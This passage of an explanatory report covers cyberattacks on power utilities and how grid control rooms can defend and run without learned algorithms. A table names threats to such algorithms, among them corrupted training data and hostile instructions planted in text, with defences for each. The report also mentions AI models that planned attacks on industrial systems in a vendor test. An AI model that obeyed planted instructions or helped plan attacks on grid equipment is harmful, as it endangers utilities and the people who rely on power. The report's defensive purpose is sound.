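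Less is known about the British case. The Irish Times' *Iran linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) quotes the government as saying that the attack affected a small-scale generator and never put the wider energy system at risk. In the latest reported attack in Kyiv, hackers replaced the electricity distributor's homepage with propaganda while residents needed the site for information about blackouts caused by Russian strikes (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*).

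The clearest official evidence of attackers using AI came in August 2026, when NSA (2026) and other US agencies warned of AI-generated scripts being used against industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. The energy sector was among the targets. CyberScoop's *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* quotes a LinkedIn post by a former CISA official, who had seen no earlier CISA alert of this kind. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing.

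Experts quoted in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) say AI has so far changed the speed and cost of attacks more than their methods. A later test suggests this advantage for attackers could grow quickly. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems, and three succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. The models received information about the targets and did not carry out their plans. Outsiders can't easily check the results because Frenos, which sells security testing, did not name the models.

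### More flaws and slow repairs

AI is also finding software flaws faster than people did. Even when defenders find a flaw first, utilities have to install the fix before attackers exploit it.

Utilities can't install every repair at once. Control equipment often has to keep running, and testing or upgrading it can interrupt service, as Sabin notes. Some old devices can't be repaired at all. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, called in November for better protection of such equipment and more money for poorly funded operators, as The IT Nerd (2026) reported in *New report urges stronger OT security*.

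A simple formula shows how delay and discovery combine. If λ exploited flaws appear in a control room's software each year and each remains open for an average of W years, the average number open at any moment is

N = λW

Suppose AI doubles the number of flaws researchers find in the control room's software from 100 to 200 a year. If attackers exploit 1.4% of them, the number exploited rises from 1.4 to 2.8 a year. When the company installs repairs twice a year, a flaw waits three months on average, so N rises from 0.35 to 0.7. To keep N at 0.35, the company would have to install repairs four times a year. POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), an article from the equipment maker Siemens Energy, puts the time AI needs to exploit a flaw at 15 minutes, so even quarterly repairs would leave many flaws open for much longer than an attacker needs.

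Learned algorithms make this harder because the company has to retest each new version. It can ease the conflict by leaving the model unchanged while patching the operating system and other software around it, then confirming that the model's outputs on a fixed set of test cases haven't changed.

### Defences, costs and North American standards

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory for companies on the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. The strictest requirements apply to the largest control rooms. Most of the threats to an algorithm have a known defence and at least some coverage in these standards:

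| Threat | Defence | Main cost | Related standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False measurements | Separate measurements by another route | Sensors, links and time to investigate mismatches | CIP-012, for data sent between control centres |
| Corrupted training data | Restricted archive with protected older copies | Storage and slower retraining | No specific requirement |
| Hostile instructions in text | Minimal permissions | Staff carry out the final step by hand | General access controls in CIP-004 and CIP-007 |
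| Tampered model or update | Signed versions, verified before installation | Managing keys and slower updates | CIP-010 |
| Theft of grid data | Local hosting | Hardware, specialists and perhaps a weaker model | CIP-011 |
| New connection into OT | One-way data transfer | Results can't return by the same path | CIP-005 |
| Careless or compromised vendor | Contractual duties to disclose flaws and limit access | Higher prices and fewer suppliers | CIP-013 |
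| Undetected intrusion | Logs stored beyond the attacker's reach | Storage and staff to read them | CIP-007, and CIP-015 from 2028 |

One-way transfer can use a device with a light transmitter on the control-room side and only a receiver on the other. Grid data can leave, but no command can come back through it. This works well for a forecast or a study that staff can check before using. An algorithm on the far side cannot actively control the grid, so a company that wants active control has to host the algorithm inside the protected network. It may have to use a smaller model there, and the cheaper models in the earlier engineering benchmark made more mistakes.

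CISA recommends sending data out of operational technology (OT) systems without giving the AI system permanent access to them. It also suggests asking vendors whether their products can run on the company's premises, and recording which data leave the network and who sent them.

Logs are useful only if they are preserved. In Poland the attackers reset devices and destroyed evidence, and staff at the smaller plant erased more when they restored their controllers. CIP-007 requires companies to keep certain security logs for at least 90 days, but investigators at the larger Polish plant found suspicious activity from March, nine months before the attack. They couldn't confirm that the same intruders were responsible.

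The standards also allow slow repairs. Under CIP-007, companies must look for applicable security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install each patch or write a plan for reducing the risk without it. A plan is sensible for equipment that can't be shut down, but it leaves the flaw in place.

Other gaps matter more for learned algorithms. CIP-012 protects measurements sent between control centres but not those sent from a substation meter to the control room, so false readings could enter on that link. CIP-010 requires large control rooms to verify the source and integrity of new software when the supplier provides a way to do so, but a company may have to decide for itself whether a file of neural-network weights counts as software. CIP-013 places duties on the utility, which must then persuade its vendors to cooperate.

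The CIP standards also focus on equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. An algorithm that controls voltage would meet that test, but a forecast that determines which power stations will be ready in four hours might not, even though a falsified one could leave operators without enough generation. A utility can voluntarily give that forecast the same protection, and should if its reserves depend on the forecast.

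## Preparing to run the grid without the algorithm

A control room may have to switch off an algorithm because of an attack, a software fault or a run of bad advice, often before anyone knows which of these is the cause. The control room then relies on its fallback, which is the set of tools, people and procedures that take over from the algorithm. There is no time to design a fallback in an emergency, so the company has to write the procedures, assign the staff and practise beforehand.

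### The fallback sequence

1. Detect the fault. Every output should carry the time the algorithm produced it, and a separate program on another machine should sound an alarm when new outputs stop arriving.
2. Stop the algorithm's actions. The operator blocks its commands at a point outside the algorithm, cancels any that are waiting and clears its old advice from the screens.
3. Put the grid in a known safe state, in which the N-1 rule holds with some margin to spare.
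4. Switch to conventional tools, or to manual work if those have failed too.
5. Tell the neighbouring operators and, if supply is at risk, the critical sites.
6. Decide when to restore the algorithm.

A reference document in NERC's *Agenda Reliability and Security Technical Committee* (2024) describes how companies already handle the third step when they lose other tools. They stop switching, watch the grid more closely, send staff to substations and ask neighbours for help. They can also reduce the flow on busy lines, which is cheap compared with a blackout. For example, replacing 200 megawatts of imports with local power that costs $30 more per megawatt-hour would add $6,000 an hour.

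According to NERC, companies generally notify their neighbours within 30 minutes of losing an essential tool. They name one contact person, describe what has failed and agree when to call again. In a control room with two operators, one can make these calls while the other works on the grid.

Operators shouldn't put the algorithm back into service just because it has restarted. In Ohio in 2003, the restarted server looked healthy while its alarms were still frozen. Engineers should first find the cause of the failure, then run the algorithm in shadow mode beside the conventional tools through at least one daily peak. If they suspect an attack, they also need a copy of the software that they know the attacker hasn't altered.

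### Freezing, reversing and handing over

When an algorithm with active control stops, the simplest response is to leave every setting where it was, but this works only for a while and only if conditions are steady. A battery supplying 100 megawatts with 150 megawatt-hours left will be empty in 90 minutes, perhaps in the middle of the evening peak. If demand is rising by 10 megawatts a minute, generators held at their last targets will be 200 megawatts short after 20 minutes.

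Reversing the algorithm's last command can be worse than leaving it in place. Suppose the algorithm raised a local power station's output at 14:00 because a line was close to its limit. If an operator undoes this at 15:00, when demand is higher, the line may overload. If the algorithm stops after step seven of a 12-step switching order, both finishing and going back may be unsafe, so the operator has to test each possible next step in a simulated copy of the grid.

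Handing all control to the operator at once can fail because the operator may need several minutes to work out what the algorithm has done. If the algorithm stopped because of unusual readings, the operator also takes over when the grid is hardest to understand.

Engineers should therefore decide in advance how each piece of equipment will respond. A transformer's voltage setting might stay unchanged for an hour. The battery might hold its output for five minutes and then move gradually to a fixed schedule. A simple voltage controller can take over immediately because it needs no information about earlier events, and the operator can take control from it later.

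### Existing duties when a tool fails

North American companies already have to prepare for the loss of control-room tools. The restoration and backup requirements below come from versions of the standards that NERC (2017) submitted to federal regulators.

| Standard | Duty | What it leaves open for an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| TOP-001 and IRO-008 | Assess the grid at least every 30 minutes | The company chooses the method |
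| TOP-010 and IRO-018 | Monitor the alarm program with a separate process | A learned advisory tool may have no such monitor |
| EOP-008 | Have backup control functions working within two hours of losing the main centre, and test them every year | The backup centre may run the same faulty algorithm |
| EOP-005 and EOP-006 | Keep a restoration plan and train operators on it every year | The company decides whether to practise without its usual software |
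| EOP-004 | Report a complete loss of monitoring or control that lasts 30 minutes | A stalled advisory tool doesn't count |

The 30-minute assessment must cover the grid's present state and what would happen after the next failure. NERC's *Compliance Implementation Guidance Real-time Assessment* (2017) gives several ways to do it without the usual tools. If readings still arrive, engineers can run studies on a separate program or compare flows with limits they calculated earlier. A company can also arrange for its reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a region, to do the assessment. If all the readings stop, the company can send people to important substations to report readings. The guidance calls them "human RTUs", after the remote terminal units that normally send the data.

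According to *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), most companies run the assessment every five minutes. If one run fails, staff have time to fix it before the half hour is up.

Engineers may also spend too long trying to repair a failed program before they start the backup assessment. Calhoun and Thiry (2021), in *Real-time Assessments*, present lessons from a federal review of nine control rooms and recommend starting the backup after a fixed time, such as 10 or 15 minutes. Without a fixed limit, an engineer who keeps expecting to fix the program in five more minutes can delay the backup for an hour. Calhoun and Thiry also ask whether neighbours know what to do, and what happens if the data link to the coordinator has failed too. A coordinator with old data could produce an assessment that looks normal even though the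 grid has since changed.

### How often control-room software fails

From 2019 to 2023, 132 companies reported 263 failures of energy management system functions that lasted at least 30 minutes, according to NERC. The average failure lasted about 73 minutes.

| What the control room lost | Failures | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|
| All monitoring or control | 140 | Communications (49) |
| State estimator or contingency analysis | 89 | Software (49) |
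| Links to substation equipment | 25 | Communications (11) |
| Data links between control centres | 6 | Communications (5) |
| Automatic generation control | 3 | Maintenance (2) |

This is about one failure per company every two and a half years. That rate is too high for the whole industry, because it leaves out companies that reported none. Anderson and colleagues count 180 transmission operators in North America. If all 140 complete losses had happened to them, they would have averaged one each about every six years.

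The figures for partial losses are probably too low, because since April 2019 companies have had to report only complete losses. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) shows total reports falling from 88 in 2018 to 58 in 2020, with a 60% drop in reported losses of the state estimator or contingency analysis. Some of the drop was real improvement, since many companies had hired round-the-clock support teams, but some failures may have gone unreported.

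None of the 263 failures led to a loss of generation, lines or customer load, which is good evidence that existing fallbacks work on ordinary days. The chance that such a failure leads to a power cut could still be as high as about 1.1% (3/263, at 95% confidence), and it is probably higher during a storm or heatwave. Control-room software also still fails in familiar ways. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announces advice from June on a control system's switch to its backup, and on a loss of telecoms that involved poor oversight of a contractor.

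These rates are a minimum for a learned algorithm that takes its data from the EMS, because it will be unavailable or unreliable when the EMS fails and will also have faults of its own. *Situational Awareness*, from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee grid reliability, mentions 99.99% uptime for control-room systems, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. It adds that the systems also have to be accurate. Uptime does not measure accuracy, since an algorithm can give wrong advice while running without interruption.

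### A stalled tool on a hot afternoon

The numbers in this example are illustrative unless a source is given. The N-1 rule limits a city's electricity imports to 1,200 megawatts. At 15:00 on a very hot day, the city is importing 1,050 megawatts, and imports are rising by 3 megawatts a minute. They will level off at 1,260 megawatts at 16:10. A 100-megawatt gas turbine in the city could keep imports within the limit, but it takes 25 minutes to start.

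In one possible future scenario, a control room uses a machine-learning tool to list the most dangerous failures and recommend remedies. Anderson and colleagues found in 2024 that few control rooms, if any, used such tools for contingency analysis. To save money, the company has stopped running the conventional program automatically. At 15:00 the tool stalls, leaving "no action needed" on the screen.

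Once someone notices the problem, an engineer needs 20 minutes for a study: 5 to load the latest readings into a study program, 12 to simulate the 12 worst failures on a standing list, and 3 to check the results with a colleague. In western North America, the software may test more than 9,000 failures in each run, according to Anderson and colleagues. Without the list, an engineer testing that many at one a minute would need more than six days.

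Imports will pass the limit at 15:50. Anderson and colleagues give 15 minutes as the usual time for correcting a breach of the most serious limits, so the operator has until 16:05. The result depends on when someone notices the stall, and on whether the operator waits for the study before starting the turbine:

| Stall noticed | Study finished | Margin at that time | Load shedding if the turbine start waits for the study | Load shedding if the turbine starts at once |
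|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | 15:25 | 75 MW | None | None |
| 15:25 | 15:45 | 15 MW | 60 MW from 16:05 to 16:10 | None |
| 15:45 | 16:05 | 45 MW over the limit | 60 MW from 16:05 to 16:30 | 60 MW from 16:05 to 16:10 |

In the middle row, an operator who starts the turbine at 15:25 avoids load shedding completely. If the study shows that the turbine wasn't needed, the company will have wasted some fuel. This is why the fallback sequence puts the safe state before the switch to other tools.

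If the last good assessment was at 15:00, the next is due by 15:30, and only the case in the first row meets that deadline. An alarm that sounds after five minutes without new output would always put the control room in that case. If the conventional program had still been running every five minutes, operators could have watched the margin shrink on a working display.

The turbine might also be out of order. The forced outage rate of conventional power stations reached 9.2% in 2025, after rarely exceeding 8% in earlier years, according to NERC figures reported by Utility Dive. Ordering the start early gives the operator time to discover a fault and find another remedy.

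Operators sometimes shed load before the next failure happens. In June 2022, storms knocked out dozens of lines in Ohio during record heat. Anderson and colleagues describe how the grid company and its coordinator checked what further failures would do and shed 500 megawatts to prevent a cascade. The two organizations ran studies throughout and compared line ratings by phone before each action. If the tool they used for these studies had stalled and they had no substitute, they could not have known how much load to shed or where.

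### Manual skill and the cost of old tools

Some skills fade faster than others. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots still handled the controls well, even if they seldom practised, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. By analogy, a grid operator might still be able to write a switching order but no longer know which line will overload if its neighbour trips.

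Operators can often estimate in their heads how much power a line will carry if another trips. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, two lines are each carrying 70% of their limit. If one trips, the other should carry about 140%. The software calculated 134.8%, so the estimate was accurate enough to show that someone had to act. Operators who have read such results off a screen for years may be slow to make the estimate themselves.

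Operators get very little practice from real emergencies. In North America, they deliberately shed load only once in 2024, in Wisconsin, according to Energy-Storage.news' *NERC report says BESS in ERCOT can improve primary frequency response*. NERC therefore wants restoration drills to include cases in which the EMS and decision-support tools are unavailable. Direct evidence that such drills work is thin, because serious control-room failures are too rare to compare control rooms that drill with those that don't. The pilot study at least suggests that operators should practise noticing the fault and working out the state of the grid more than operating the controls.

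A trainer can freeze the algorithm in the simulator without warning and record how long the team takes to notice, finish an assessment and make the first call. Unlike a pass mark, these times show whether the fallback would have worked in the heatwave.

Operators also need conventional tools that still work. Engineers have to update the old program's grid model whenever a line or power station opens or closes, or its results will not match the current grid. If the program's licence, computers and two engineers cost $700,000 a year, they use up 7% of a $10 million annual saving from the algorithm. The company could also have operators run the real grid with the old tools for one 12-hour shift a month. Those shifts make up 1.6% of the year, so the company would give up about $164,000 of the saving. It should count both costs when deciding whether the algorithm is worth having.

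### Black start

A black start restores power to a grid that has shut down completely. Most power stations can't start by themselves, because their pumps and fans need electricity. Restoration begins with a few that can, often hydroelectric stations or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel generators. Operators use one of these to energise a line to a larger station, start that station, and connect some customers to give the generators a steady load. They extend this island of restored supply until they can join it to another island.

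Each step can undo the previous ones. For example, a line that carries little power raises the voltage. According to Anderson and colleagues, 100 kilometres of 500-kilovolt line produces at least 100 megavars of reactive power, compared with about 4 for a 115-kilovolt line. They recommend building the first paths from 115-kilovolt lines.

Connecting customers lowers the frequency. Suppose a 60-hertz island has 0.8 gigawatt-seconds of energy in its rotating machines, and operators connect the 12-megawatt feeder that supplies a hospital. The frequency at first falls at

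60 × 0.012 / (2 × 0.8) = 0.45 hertz a second

until the generators respond. After a long power cut, refrigerators and air conditioners all start together, and the feeder might draw 24 megawatts. The frequency would then fall twice as fast, so the hospital may have to wait until more generators are running.

Restoration plans differ, but operators usually send power first to other power stations and to cooling systems at nuclear stations. Substations, control centres and telecoms also come early because operators need them to continue the restoration. Hospitals usually rank high among customers, and an airport's air traffic control may rank well above its terminals. Because location also affects the order, a small hospital near the first lines to be re-energised may get power within an hour if the generators need some load there, while a large one at the far end of the grid may wait all day.

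FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC studied eight companies, all of which said they could carry out their restoration plans without the EMS, though more slowly and with more staff (FERC, 2017). They would send people to substations, take switching instructions by phone and rely on power stations to control the frequency. The state estimator and contingency analysis would be unavailable early in a restoration, but operators would not need them then because engineers had already studied the planned steps.

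These results are encouraging, but FERC chose volunteers it regarded as competent and based its conclusions on documents and interviews, not on a real blackout. The companies worried most about communication, because mobile and satellite phone networks could be overloaded when everyone needs them. Substation batteries can also run down before crews arrive. If an attack had disabled the software and could recur, some companies would keep the restored islands separate so that a second failure couldn't black out all of them.

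A learned algorithm should normally stay off during a black start. An island with three power stations is very unlike the grid in the algorithm's training data, and the engineers' step-by-step plan is easier to check.

### What hospitals and airports can arrange

A hospital or airport should ask its distribution company how long restoration could take, and plan its fuel, water and staffing for a slow restoration. Britain's restoration standard requires NESO to be able, by the end of 2026, to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all of it within five days. Even if NESO meets that standard, a hospital with fuel for one day could run out before its power returns.

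Each site also needs a warning it can act on when load shedding becomes likely, but not every time a control-room program stalls. In the middle row of the heatwave example, an operator who waits for the study can see at 15:45 that customers may lose power at 16:05. In those 20 minutes, a hospital could start its generators, delay an operation and empty its lifts, and an airport could hold passengers before security. The control room may not know which number to call, so the warning will probably go through the distribution company. The control room, the distribution company and the site should test the warning chain together without using mobile phones.

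Site tests should include disconnecting the real grid supply, at a quiet time and with clinical or operational staff ready. Just starting a generator doesn't show whether the switches, pumps and computers will transfer to it. The test should at least occasionally run for many hours at full load, and it should include the return to grid power. Airports with several supplies should also time the manual switching between them, because this switching delayed Heathrow's reopening in 2025.

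The site should be ready for grid power to return and then fail again, as happened in parts of Spain in 2025. It can keep its generators running until the distribution company confirms that the supply is stable. It can also tell the company how much power it will draw at first and leave large chillers off until the operator agrees. A hospital that needs 3 megawatts instead of 6 in the first hour is easier to reconnect, particularly if it has its own feeder.
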